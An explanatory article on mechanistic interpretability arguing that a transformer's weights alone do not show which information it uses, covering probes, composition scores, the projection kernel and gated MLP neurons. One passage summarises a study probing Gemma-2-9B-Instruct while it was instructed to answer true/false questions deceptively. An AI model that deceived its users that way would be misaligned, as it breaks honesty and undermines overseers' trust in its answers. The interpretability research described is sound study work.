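# Why Knowing a Neural Network's Weights Does Not Settle Which Information It Uses

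## What it means for a network to encode, read and use information

A trained neural network consists of a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations and a long list of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. Running the network on an input produces more numbers, called activations, which depend on the input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's outputs by studying both its weights and its activations. One of their oldest tools is the probe, a small classifier trained on the activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a statement is true.

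Even if a probe predicts a property almost perfectly, that does not establish that the network uses the property, because the probe is a separate device and the network may contain nothing that works like it. A researcher who also has every weight is better placed to find out, since the weights contain all of the network's machinery. Whether the weights are enough depends on what "use" means and on how that machinery works. In today's language models, the machinery is almost always a transformer.

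### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a vector. Later work has largely adopted the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Every component takes a linear projection of this vector as its input ("reads" from it) and adds its output to the vector ("writes" to it). The stream at any depth is therefore the token's initial vector plus everything that components have added so far. A final matrix, the unembedding, turns the stream into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

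Attention heads move information between positions. If $x_t$ is the stream at position $t$, a head scores each position $j$ that it can attend to by $x_t^\top W_{QK}\,x_j$, up to a constant factor, where the QK matrix $W_{QK}$ is the product of the head's query and key weights. A softmax turns the scores into positive attention weights $A_{tj}$ that sum to one, and the head then adds $\sum_j A_{tj} W_{OV}\,x_j$ to the stream at $t$. The OV matrix $W_{OV}$, the product of the output and value weights, determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to.

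MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on each position separately and consist of neurons. A neuron computes one number, $z = w_{in}\cdot x + b$, passes it through a nonlinear function $\sigma$, and adds $\sigma(z)\,w_{out}$ to the stream. A common $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, define a feature as a geometric structure in the activations that predicts a concept and causally matters to its expression. A narrower definition works better here because it leaves open whether anything depends on the feature. Under this definition, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction $f$ in its activations. The product $w_{in}\cdot f$ is then how much one unit of the feature changes a neuron's input, and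 anyone with the weights and the direction can compute it without running the network.

### Encoded, readable, read, used

Information is *encoded* if an outside decoder, such as a probe, can recover it from the activations. It is *readable* by a component if it lies in a direction that the component's input weights respond to. A component *reads* it on a given input if changing the information would change the component's output. The network *uses* it on a given input if changing the information would change the network's output.

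A toy network shows the difference between information that is encoded, readable, read and used. Its stream has three entries, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each either 0 or 1, and a ReLU neuron computes $z = 2a + 2b - 3$. A probe recovers $c$ perfectly, so $c$ is encoded, but this neuron cannot read it because its weight on $c$ is zero. Its weight on $a$ is 2, so $a$ is readable, but whether the neuron reads it depends on $b$. When $b = 0$, $z$ is $-3$ if $a$ is 0 and $-1$ if $a$ is 1, so the neuron writes nothing in either case and does not read $a$. When $b = 1$, changing $a$ from 0 to 1 raises the neuron's activation from 0 to 1, so the neuron reads $a$. If we add a second neuron that computes the same $z$ but writes the opposite vector, both neurons read $a$ whenever $b = 1$, but their contributions cancel. The output then never depends on $a$, so the network does not use it.

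Encoding, reading and use are all harder to pin down in real networks. A transformer normalises the residual stream before each component, dividing it by a factor that depends on all of its entries, so even a change in an "unreadable" direction slightly alters everything the component reads. A probe that is too simple can miss information that the network uses. "Output" may mean the logits or the final answer, and a change can alter the logits without changing the answer.

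The differences between encoding, reading and using information show up in practice. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), researchers disturbed the activations of OLMo language models at one sentence in a short list, then asked the models which sentence it was. A linear probe could identify the sentence even on trials where the model answered wrongly.

Reading information often does not amount to using it, because later parts of a network compensate for earlier ones. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) documented that when one attention layer's contribution was removed, another layer made up for it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traced the same behaviour to individual heads in Pythia-1B over a million tokens, and found it common in later layers, though imperfect. The answer did pass through the head in the undisturbed run, but that alone does not count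 as use, which is deliberately defined by what the output depends on, whatever route the information takes. For the same reason, Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged performance after a removal does not prove the information unused, since a second copy may exist elsewhere in the network, and changing the information means changing every copy.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on sequences of nested brackets. To close a bracket correctly, the model needs the type of the most recent unclosed opener. A probe could also decode the nesting depth (correlation 0.67 with the true depth in the base model), but removing the depth direction from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy on four harder versions of the task. Masking the attention link from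 the closing bracket to its opener lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, while masking a random link lowered it by 0.014.

A further experiment by the same team shows that the second head does read the probe-aligned directions, although the earlier result looked like encoding without use. Removing these directions, only eight dimensions in total, from the head's queries and keys while leaving the stream itself alone reduced attention to the correct opener by 0.78. The two results probably differ because the probes came from the output of the last block, after the head has done its reading, so the two interventions may affect the information at different points. Any claim about use should therefore state where in the network the researcher made the change.

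### Small changes and full replacements

The result also depends on the size of the change. An infinitesimal change amounts to taking a gradient. A full replacement, called activation patching, swaps an activation for its value on a different input, reruns the rest of the network and compares outputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses the function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ to show how much the two results can differ. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises $f$ by 0.993, almost its whole range, but the slope at $x = 1$ is only 0.034, so the gradient there makes $x$ look almost irrelevant.

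Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested how well gradients estimate the effect of replacing an activation in language models. If $M(a)$ is the output score as a function of an activation $a$, replacement measures $M(a+\delta) - M(a)$, and the gradient estimate, which takes less computation, is $\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$. The leading error term is $\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$, where $H$ holds the second derivatives of $M$. Across fourteen pairings of model and task, the average error on the five most important components ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by replacement but 27th by the gradient estimate, which understated its effect 4.4-fold. Most of the error came from nonlinearities downstream of the component, and correcting the estimate with a neuron's own curvature made it worse. Knowing exactly how one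 component responds therefore does not help much in predicting how the rest of the network will respond to it.

Sometimes a network hardly reacts to a change until the change is large enough, and a gradient taken beforehand does not predict the larger response. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations early in six language models towards a chosen direction and measured how much the activations in a late layer changed. Small rotations had little effect, but past a certain angle the response grew sharply. Attention also has a threshold. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after its score has changed by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, or 4.6 for a weight of 0.01.

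Replacing a property's encoded value is usually a better test than deleting it, because people want to know whether the output would have differed if the property had been different. Replacement works best when the new value is one that occurs on some real input. Deleting a direction can produce activations that never occur in normal operation, and the resulting damage is then weak evidence about how the network normally works.

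### Two tests of decodability

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that being able to decode information from a network is a poor guide to whether the network uses it. The study tested six grammatical properties in BERT, a language model that predicts words from context on both sides. For each property, it removed every direction in BERT's final representation from which a linear classifier, or probe, could still detect the property, then measured whether word prediction got worse. A probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. Removing that information left word-prediction accuracy at 94.2%, compared with 94.0% before. Fine-grained part of speech was about as decodable, at 89.5%, but removing it cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Across the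 six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removal reduced word-prediction accuracy (p = 0.87), but the phrase-boundary result is stronger evidence because six points are too few to establish much about a correlation.

The method removed hundreds of directions for some properties, and unrelated information with them. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the six removals and found that in two of them, deleting the same number of random directions did more harm. With a more precise method, removing fine-grained part of speech left accuracy at 65.4%, against 93.9% for random removal, so the effect is real but much smaller than it first appeared. They lacked the data to retest phrase boundaries, but the original finding of no damage there is more convincing because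 the method removed too much. The model could still use a nonlinear copy of the information, or use the information at an earlier layer, and Elazar and colleagues did find some dependence on phrase boundaries in BERT's middle layers when they masked the word to be predicted.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as it judged factual statements "True" or "False" under an instruction to answer deceptively. A probe direction $w$ at layer 20 separated true statements from false ones. They broke the activations into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They first ranked the features by how closely each feature's direction $d_i$ aligned with the probe, $|w\cdot d_i|$, which can be computed without activations. A second ranking used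 the gradient of the model's True-versus-False margin. The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. The team then removed 16 features at a time and counted how often the answer flipped.

| How the 16 features were chosen | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the probe, weighted by how strongly each feature fires | 17.6% | 0.40 |
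| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Alignment with the probe only | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Gradient only | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| At random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the entire probe direction $w$ flipped 18.1% of answers, so the paper's title slightly overstates the result. Geometry alone failed to identify the features behind this effect, but adding information about which features fire on actual inputs fixed the problem. The gradient ranking did poorly because of the familiar difference between the effect of changing something slightly and the effect of removing it. The experiment covers only one layer of one model, and $w$ belongs to the probe, so the result applies only by analogy to the input weights of the network's own components.

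### The claim, stated exactly

Apart from small numerical differences, a network's weights and an input together determine everything the network does. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, for example, some reruns did not reproduce the saved activations within the set tolerance, and the results depended on which implementation of attention ran. Anyone who has the weights and an input can still change a feature, rerun the network and see whether a component or the output responds. Once the input is given, then, the weights do determine which information the network uses.

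Weights inspected without activations do not show what components read on the inputs that occur. In the toy network, the weights show that the neuron reads $a$ exactly when $b = 1$, but not how often $b$ is 1. If $b$ is always 0 in practice, the neuron never reads $a$, and its weight of 2 on $a$ has no effect. How often $b$ is 1 depends on the input distribution, which is the set of inputs, and their frequencies, that a claim about use covers. In a large model, it is also hard to work out from the weights when a neuron reads a feature, because the condition may involve thousands of other features and every earlier layer.

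Weights alone don't determine which features a transformer uses because the network is nonlinear. In a purely linear network, moving the stream by $\delta$ along $f$ would change the output by the same amount on every input, so the weights would be enough to determine which features matter. A real transformer's weights can still show that a neuron doesn't read a particular feature. If $w_{in}\cdot f$ is zero, then, ignoring rescaling, the neuron doesn't read $f$ on any input.

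## What weights alone can show: readable directions and composition scores

The argument about a neuron with zero weight on a feature also applies to components with many input weights. Let $W$ be the matrix of these weights, with one row for each number that the component computes from the residual stream. Moving the stream by $\delta$ along a direction $f$ changes those numbers by $\delta\,Wf$. If $Wf = 0$, the move doesn't change the component's output, whatever else the stream contains, again ignoring rescaling. The directions for which $Wf = 0$ make up the null space of $W$. We can find them from the weights alone, and no experiment on data can overturn the result.

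### What the parts of GPT-2 small can read

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a common test case because it is small and researchers know a lot about it. Its stream has 768 entries, and each of its twelve layers has twelve attention heads and an MLP with 3,072 neurons. A head's value weights turn the 768 entries into 64 numbers, so they respond to at most 64 independent directions and have a null space of at least 704 dimensions. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) reports that every query, key, value and output matrix in the model has the full 64 dimensions, though some of these are very weak.

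A head also reads through its keys and queries, each of which is likewise limited to 64 dimensions. Keys and values come from the position the head attends to, and the query comes from the position it writes to. One head can therefore respond to at most 128 dimensions of an earlier token's stream, and the weights alone rule out the other 640.

For a whole layer, the same argument rules out almost nothing, because some other component in the layer can usually read what one head cannot. The value weights of twelve heads have $12 \times 64 = 768$ rows in total, just enough to span the 768-dimensional stream if the rows are linearly independent. The MLP has 3,072 rows, so a direction it cannot read would have to satisfy 3,072 equations in 768 unknowns, and in general only the zero vector does.

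GPT-2 has one direction that no component can read. Before each component reads the stream, normalisation subtracts the average of the 768 entries from every entry, so adding the same number to all of them doesn't affect any component. Elhage and colleagues point out that this step removes exactly one dimension. The normalisation then multiplies each entry by a learned gain, so anyone computing a component's null space first has to multiply those gains into its input weights.

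Other exact zeros are rare. A random direction has, on average, one twelfth of its squared length (about 29% of its length) inside the 64 dimensions that a head's value weights read. Feature directions are not random, but ordinary training doesn't force their products with a head's weights to be exactly zero. Researchers therefore have to treat small products as zero, and the right cutoff depends on the activations. A weight of 0.01 on a feature that reaches 300 moves a neuron's input by 3, while a weight of 1 on a feature that never exceeds 0.5 moves it by at most 0.5.

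The null space also covers only the directions that a head cannot read at its point in the network, and the information they carry may still reach the head another way. An earlier MLP might read a property from one of these directions and write it back along one that the head can read. To show that a head never responds to a property, a researcher would have to rule out every such route.

### The composition score

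The same test works for pairs of heads. Whatever an earlier head adds to the stream has the form $W_1 x$, where $W_1$ is its OV matrix. If a later head applies a matrix $W_2$ to its input and the product $W_2W_1$ is zero, the later head cannot directly read anything that the earlier one writes. Elhage and colleagues turned the size of this product into a score:

$$C(W_2, W_1) = \frac{\|W_2W_1\|_F}{\|W_2\|_F\,\|W_1\|_F}$$

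The Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $W$. A later head can receive an earlier head's output in three places, so each pair of heads has three scores.

| Kind of composition | $W_2$ | Where the earlier head's output enters |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Transpose of the later head's QK matrix | The attention score, from the position that is attending |
| Key | The later head's QK matrix | The attention score, from the position being attended to |
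| Value | The later head's OV matrix | The information that the later head copies |

A score means little without knowing what unrelated heads would get. Any matrix can be broken down into perpendicular directions that it reads, perpendicular directions that it writes, and a strength, or singular value, that links each direction read to a direction written. A head's matrix in GPT-2 small has 64 of these. Let $u_j$ be the directions that the earlier head writes and $v_i$ the directions that the later head reads. Yamagiwa and colleagues show that the squared score is then a weighted average of squared overlaps,

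$$C^2 = \sum_{i,j} p_i\,q_j\,(v_i\cdot u_j)^2,$$

where $p_i$ and $q_j$ are each direction's share of its matrix's total squared strength, and each set of shares sums to one.

Suppose first that all 64 singular values in each matrix are equal. The squared score is then the average of $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ squared overlaps. Two random unit vectors in 768 dimensions have an average squared overlap of $1/768$, so unrelated heads score about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. The score is highest when the later head reads exactly the 64 dimensions that the earlier head writes. The two sets of directions can then be lined up so that 64 overlaps are 1 and the rest are 0, which gives an average of $64/4{,}096 = 1/64$ and a score of 0.125.

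In practice, singular values are unequal. The typical chance level stays at 0.036, because a weighted average of overlaps that each average $1/768$ also averages $1/768$. But the maximum score rises towards 1, which a pair of heads would reach if the same single direction dominated both matrices. Most of the score can then come from a few strong directions.

The formula implicitly assumes that the inputs $x$ are spread evenly over all directions, in which case $\|W\|_F$ equals the root-mean-square length of $Wx$. The activations of real transformers are not spread evenly, as Yamagiwa and colleagues note, so a strong direction can dominate the score even if the model's inputs rarely produce activations along it.

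### Two-layer models

Elhage and colleagues first used the score on a two-layer transformer with attention heads and no MLPs, subtracting the average for random matrices of the same shape. Their diagram showed only one significant kind of connection, key composition between a single first-layer head, which mostly attends to the previous token, and several second-layer heads. The second-layer heads turned out to be induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came after it.

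This connection explains how an induction head finds the right place. Suppose that "Potter" followed "Harry" earlier in the text and the current token is "Harry" again. At "Potter", the first-layer head has already added to the stream the information that the previous token was "Harry". The induction head's key uses this information to match "Potter" with the current token, so the head attends to "Potter". The researchers used the weights to choose which heads to examine, then confirmed what those heads did by running the model on random token sequences repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right places, even though ordinary word statistics are no help on such sequences.

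The diagram was wrong because of a bug in a library that the team had written to speed up calculations. Rotating the order of a matrix product doesn't change its trace or eigenvalues, but the library also rotated the order when computing the Frobenius norm, which can change. For example, with $A = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ and $B = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$, $AB$ has norm 0 and $BA$ has norm 1. The faulty formula measured how much an induction head built its query from the same subspace into which the previous-token head had moved data. The induction mechanism requires this overlap, so the formula picked out that mechanism and filtered out other composition.

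In the corrected diagram, the main connection is as important as before, but the model has more composition than the original showed. Two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The error had made the original diagram neater, and therefore more persuasive.

Measuring such scores while a mechanism forms gives better evidence that they can track it. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, trained a two-layer model with one head per layer on sequences in which a stretch of 10 to 19 tokens occurs twice. They compared the subspace spanned by the ten directions that the first head writes most strongly with the subspace spanned by the ten that the second head's QK matrix reads most strongly. Their score was the cosine between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. It jumped when the model began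 to copy sequences unlike its training data, with longer repeated stretches and a different mix of tokens. A one-layer model never learned to do this. But because each layer had only one head, the experiment could not test whether the score identifies the right pair of heads.

### Heads known to interact in GPT-2 small

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tested the composition score on a larger model, GPT-2 small. They used a circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues had already mapped by running the model and intervening on it. The circuit completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". A duplicate-token head (3.0, meaning layer 3, head 0) detects that "John" has occurred before. Four inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) receive this information and reduce the attention that a mover head (9.9)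 pays to "John". The mover head then copies "Mary".

These heads are known to interact, yet their composition scores were not reliably higher than those of random heads. Merullo and colleagues had more success when they split each head's matrix into its 64 singular components, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another, and scored the components separately. When paired with the mover head, component 2 of head 8.6, written 8.6.2, scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's components. The highest of 64 draws from a bell curve is typically a little over two standard deviations above the mean. The other inhibition heads also had a dominant component, and head 3.0 had two that stood out in value composition with the inhibition heads.

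Splitting a head into components helps because the head's squared score is the average of its components' squared scores, weighted by their squared strengths. If a head has 64 equally strong components, and 63 score at the chance level of 0.036 while one scores 0.2, the head as a whole scores 0.044, which is hard to distinguish from the scores of unrelated heads.

Merullo and colleagues tested whether the model used these components by deleting them one at a time, setting each one's singular value to zero. They measured the effect on the inhibition score, which is the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the repeated one. Deleting the component with the highest composition score generally lowered the inhibition score by 7% to 14%, although the effect was weak for head 7.3. The effects are modest, but each comes from removing one of 64 components in one of four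 heads that do similar work.

A second test did the reverse and kept only one component in each inhibition head. Keeping the component that composed most strongly with the mover head gave an inhibition score of about 0.3, compared with 0.7 in the intact model. Keeping the component with the largest singular value, the direction the head writes most strongly, gave 0.04. The strength of composition between the two heads' weights was therefore a much better guide to what the mover head used than the size of the singular value.

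Merullo and colleagues also tested the components by swapping their values between closely matched prompts. The swap reduced the gap between the two names' logits by 97.5% and changed the answer in 35% of cases. These results, from directions found in the weights, were fairly close to the 111.5% and 45.1% achieved by a direction that other researchers had optimised for the same purpose using gradients on data.

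The method failed on key composition, the kind Elhage and colleagues had found in their two-layer model. No component stood out between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5, probably because a previous-token head has to pass on more information than an inhibition head. An inhibition head has to signal which of two names to avoid. In further experiments, scaling one component up or down switched the mover head's attention between the first name and the second, which showed that a single number can carry this signal. A previous-token head has to pass on which of some 50,000 tokens came before, and that probably takes many directions, none of which would dominate.

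### Counting shared dimensions

If a signal is spread over many directions, it may be better to ignore their strengths and count how many dimensions the two heads share. The projection kernel that Yamagiwa and colleagues propose does this by adding up the squared overlaps without weights:

$$PK = \sum_{i,j}(v_i\cdot u_j)^2$$

For heads in GPT-2 small, the kernel ranges from 0 to 64. When two subspaces share some dimensions and are otherwise perpendicular, it equals the number of shared dimensions. Random subspaces average $4{,}096/768$, or about 5.3, with a standard deviation of only about 0.11 according to Yamagiwa and colleagues' approximation.

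A small example shows how the projection kernel differs from the composition score. Suppose one head writes along two directions with strengths 3 and 1, another reads along two directions with the same strengths, and they have exactly one direction in common. The composition score is $9/10 = 0.9$ if the shared direction is the strong one for both heads, and $1/10 = 0.1$ if it is the weak one for both. This score reflects how much would get through if inputs were spread evenly. The kernel is 1 in both cases because it ignores how strongly each head uses the shared direction.

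Across the 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, the two measures mostly agree, with rank correlations of 0.89 for query composition, 0.84 for key composition and 0.87 for value composition. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations are $-0.25$, $-0.11$ and 0.19. The drop is partly a statistical artefact, because selecting pairs that are high on either measure lowers the correlation even when the measures are closely related. It still matters in practice, because a researcher would investigate the top pairs, and these are largely different for the two measures.

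A stronger reason to distrust the composition score is that it can change when the weights are rewritten in an equivalent form. Two common preprocessing steps change GPT-2's weights without changing its output. One multiplies the normalisation's gains into the input weights, and the other removes from the output weights the one direction that no component can read. Yamagiwa and colleagues listed the top 20 pairs of heads for each of the three kinds of composition before and after these steps. With the composition score, only 16 of the 60 pairs stayed in the top 20, including just one of the 20 for query composition. With the projection kernel, 57 stayed. Since the rewritten model computes the same thing, a change in ranking cannot reflect a change in which heads interact. The gains do affect what a head reads, so the rewritten weights are the better ones to score.

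The projection kernel also identifies heads in the known circuit better than the composition score does. Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked pairs of heads by each measure and tested how well the top of the ranking picked out the 36 heads, of 144, with a known role. They scored each ranking by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and would be roughly 0.25 for a random one, since a quarter of the heads count as correct. The kernel averaged 0.395, while the composition score averaged 0.265, barely better than guessing. The kernel also averaged higher in two other small models.

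In GPT-2 small, the kernel gives high scores to connections from previous-token heads, including 4.11, to induction heads, which fits the idea that these connections use many directions at once. But it misses some known connections. For example, Wang and colleagues had reported a connection from the duplicate-token heads to an inhibition head's keys, yet what those heads write overlaps little with what the keys read. The test also only checks whether a head belongs to the circuit, so a pair of circuit heads that never interact would still count as evidence for the measure.

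Trained heads also generally overlap more than random ones. When Yamagiwa and colleagues compared weights of the same type (queries with queries, outputs with outputs and so on), they found an average kernel of 7.7 in the rewritten weights, many standard deviations above the 5.3 expected by chance. To be meaningful, a score therefore has to be clearly higher than those of other trained heads, not just higher than chance.

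### Finding circuits in the weights

Merullo and colleagues recovered most of the name-completion circuit without running the model, which is the best result for these methods. They started with component 7.9.6, in one of the inhibition heads, and looked for earlier heads that composed strongly with it and later heads that it composed with. The heads in the known circuit stood out, and much more clearly than in a search using whole heads. A researcher who had found one piece of the circuit could have used the weights to find most of the others, saving many experiments.

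This search relied on data both to choose its starting point and to interpret its results. It could start from 7.9.6 because earlier experiments on prompts had identified 7.9 as an inhibition head. The heads in the circuit were also already known, and the judgment that they stood out was made by eye. Starting from a random component would also produce a list of strongly connected heads, but it wouldn't show what the connections were for or whether any task depended on them.

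Merullo and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for new connections. Component 8.3.0 had the strongest composition with the mover head of any component in earlier layers, though nobody had previously linked head 8.3 to copying. Deleting 8.3.0 changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01 on the name-completion prompts. Components with weaker connections to the same mover head had a much larger effect on those prompts.

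Head 8.3 may well help the mover head choose what to copy on some other kinds of text. On ordinary web text, head 8.3 often attends to words that could plausibly come next. In a test with verbs and nouns, it gave about 35% of its attention to nouns that suited the verb and about 5% to nouns that did not. Adding a large multiple of the component's output direction to the stream raised the mover head's average attention to the words that 8.3 had picked out from 9% to 12%, although the effect varied a lot between examples. The weights correctly showed that the mover head could read 8.3.0, but it was necessary to run the model to learn that 8.3.0 made almost no difference on one task and might matter elsewhere.

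Yamagiwa and colleagues similarly found that head 4.7 had unusually high overlap with many earlier and later heads. From this they guessed that it was an identity head, one that mostly attends to its own position and passes on the information there, and measured attention patterns confirmed the guess. It is still unclear how much the head contributes, because the stream carries the same information forward without it.

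Composition scores for pairs of heads ignore the MLPs between the heads. They also don't measure whether the earlier head writes along the shared direction on a given prompt, or whether the resulting change in an attention score is large enough to matter after the softmax compares it with the scores at every other position. The scores are harder to define for many newer models, which rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions, so a head no longer has a single QK matrix to put into the formula. The same kind of product can also connect individual features instead of whole heads. This gives a more detailed map, but the model may still not use a connection that the map shows as strong.

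### A mapped nervous system

Biologists have a comparable wiring map for the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The responses differed from the predictions of models based on the wiring. Experiments with mutant worms showed that part of the difference came from chemical signals that travel outside the mapped connections, sometimes between neurons with no direct connection. In an artificial network, researchers can see every operation that a signal passes through. The worm's map also gives only rough clues to the strength and sign of each connection, whereas a network's weights give both exactly. The worm therefore shows that function can differ from what a wiring map suggests, but the size of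 that difference can't be used to estimate how far an artificial network's behaviour will differ from what its weights suggest.

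## MLP layers: how the input decides which neurons pass information on

Composition scores treat the path between two attention heads as linear, so they leave out the MLP layers in between. An MLP layer also has fixed input and output weights, but each neuron applies a nonlinear function between them. The input therefore determines how much of its signal each neuron passes on, which is known as gating. Multiplying the two weight matrices would give a fixed connection strength between any input feature and any output direction, but this number can be misleading because it ignores gating.

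### ReLU neurons switch on and off

Replacing a negative number with zero is the same as multiplying it by zero, so a ReLU layer can be written exactly as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{out}\,D(x)\,(W_{in}\,x + b),$$

where $D(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron whose input is positive and a 0 for every other neuron. The weights never change, but the layer responds to a small change in the stream through the matrix $W_{out}D(x)W_{in}$, which is different whenever a different set of neurons is on.

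A neuron might have a weight of $+1$ on feature $f$, a weight of $-2$ on feature $g$ and a bias of $-0.5$. When $g$ is absent, turning $f$ on moves the neuron's input from $-0.5$ to $0.5$ and its output from 0 to 0.5. When $g$ is present, turning $f$ on moves the input from $-2.5$ to $-1.5$, and the output stays at 0. The weight on $f$ is 1 in both cases, but $f$ changes the output only when $g$ is absent. As in the earlier toy network, the weights determine exactly when the output is above 0 (when the strength of $f$ exceeds 0.5 plus twice the strength of $g$), but not how often this happens in text.

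For a whole layer, the connection from a feature $f$ to an output direction $u$ is a sum over the neurons that are on:

$$\sum_{i\ \text{on}} (u\cdot w_{out,i})\,(w_{in,i}\cdot f).$$

Suppose one neuron contributes $+1$ to this sum and another contributes $-1$. Multiplying the two weight matrices without $D(x)$ gives 0, which looks like no connection. But the connection is $+1$ on an input that turns on only the first neuron, and $-1$ on an input that turns on only the second. Ignoring the gating can therefore hide real connections as well as suggest false ones. A layer with 3,072 neurons, the number in GPT-2 small, has up to $2^{3072}$ on–off patterns, too many to check one by one.

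GPT-2 uses the GELU, a smooth variant of the ReLU. The GELU multiplies each neuron's input $z$ by a fraction between 0 and 1, which is about 0.16 when $z$ is $-1$ and 0.98 when $z$ is 2. The entries of $D(x)$ are then fractions, and the layer's response to a small change in its input also depends on how quickly those fractions change with $z$.

### Gates that can reverse a sign

Most current language models use gated neurons, which have two sets of input weights. The commonest kind is SwiGLU, and *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that use it. A SwiGLU neuron takes two readings of the stream, $g = w_{gate}\cdot x$ and $u = w_{in}\cdot x$, and adds

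$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u\,w_{out}, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}},$$

to the stream. The gate reading $g$ therefore sets the number by which the neuron multiplies $u$.

| Gate reading $g$ | Multiplier | Activation when $u = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $-1$ | $-0.27$ | $-0.27$ |
| $-6$ | $-0.015$ | $-0.015$ |

If the neuron reads a feature with weight 1 through $w_{in}$, the same feature at the same strength can push the output along $w_{out}$, push it the opposite way, or have no effect. A ReLU neuron can block a feature's effect but can't reverse its sign.

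The gate and $w_{in}$ usually respond to different directions. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the weight vectors of individual neurons in 12 models and found that $w_{gate}$ and $w_{in}$ are mostly close to perpendicular. Two perpendicular vectors can still both respond to the same concept. For example, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ each have a cosine of 0.71 with $(1,1)$. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking and suggest that it makes detection more precise, since the neuron activates positively only when both readings are positive, apart from small values that appear when the gate reading is negative.

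When the gate is wide open, $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$ is nearly equal to $g$, and the activation is close to the product

$$gu = \tfrac14\left[(u+g)^2 - (u-g)^2\right].$$

The neuron then responds most positively to streams along $w_{in}+w_{gate}$ and most negatively to streams along $w_{gate}-w_{in}$. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, therefore treat each gated neuron as two features, one for each sign. (The product is exact in bilinear MLPs, which leave out the SiLU.) So the weights alone can be a good guide to what strongly activates a gated neuron, but a poorer guide to its weak activations and to which streams occur in practice.

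An account based on weights can wrongly predict how a neuron activates, as it does for neuron 31.9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B. Gerstner and Schütze examined this neuron's strong activations on 20 million tokens of the model's training data and found that it often activated positively, especially on punctuation before "meanwhile" or "instead". Its weights suggest mostly negative activations. The gate and input weights point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of $-0.72$, so a stream that makes the gate reading positive should tend to make the input reading negative.

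After words such as "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, the gate reading is slightly negative and this neuron adds the direction for "again" to the stream, although its weights suggest that it removes that direction. Gerstner and Schütze picked the neuron because they expected it to be easy to interpret, so this example doesn't show how often weights are misleading in this way.

Weak negative values affect many neurons. In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) studied ten gated models and called a gate closed when its reading was zero or below. At a given token, 62% to 83% of gates were closed. In the layers they focused on, 53% to 91% of neurons have output weights that point at least slightly in the same direction as their input weights. Judging by these two weight vectors alone, we would expect such a neuron to strengthen whatever it reads, but when its gate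 is closed, it subtracts a little instead.

These small subtractions add up. On average, the next MLP subtracted 15% to 46% of a direction's size in the stream, although it amplified between a fifth and a third of individual directions. Earlier researchers noticed that adjacent layers partly cancel each other, and suggested that later layers were removing particular features. But Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that an MLP reduces the previous layer's contribution no more than it reduces what that layer wrote at a different token. The cancellation is therefore weak evidence that the model removes particular features.

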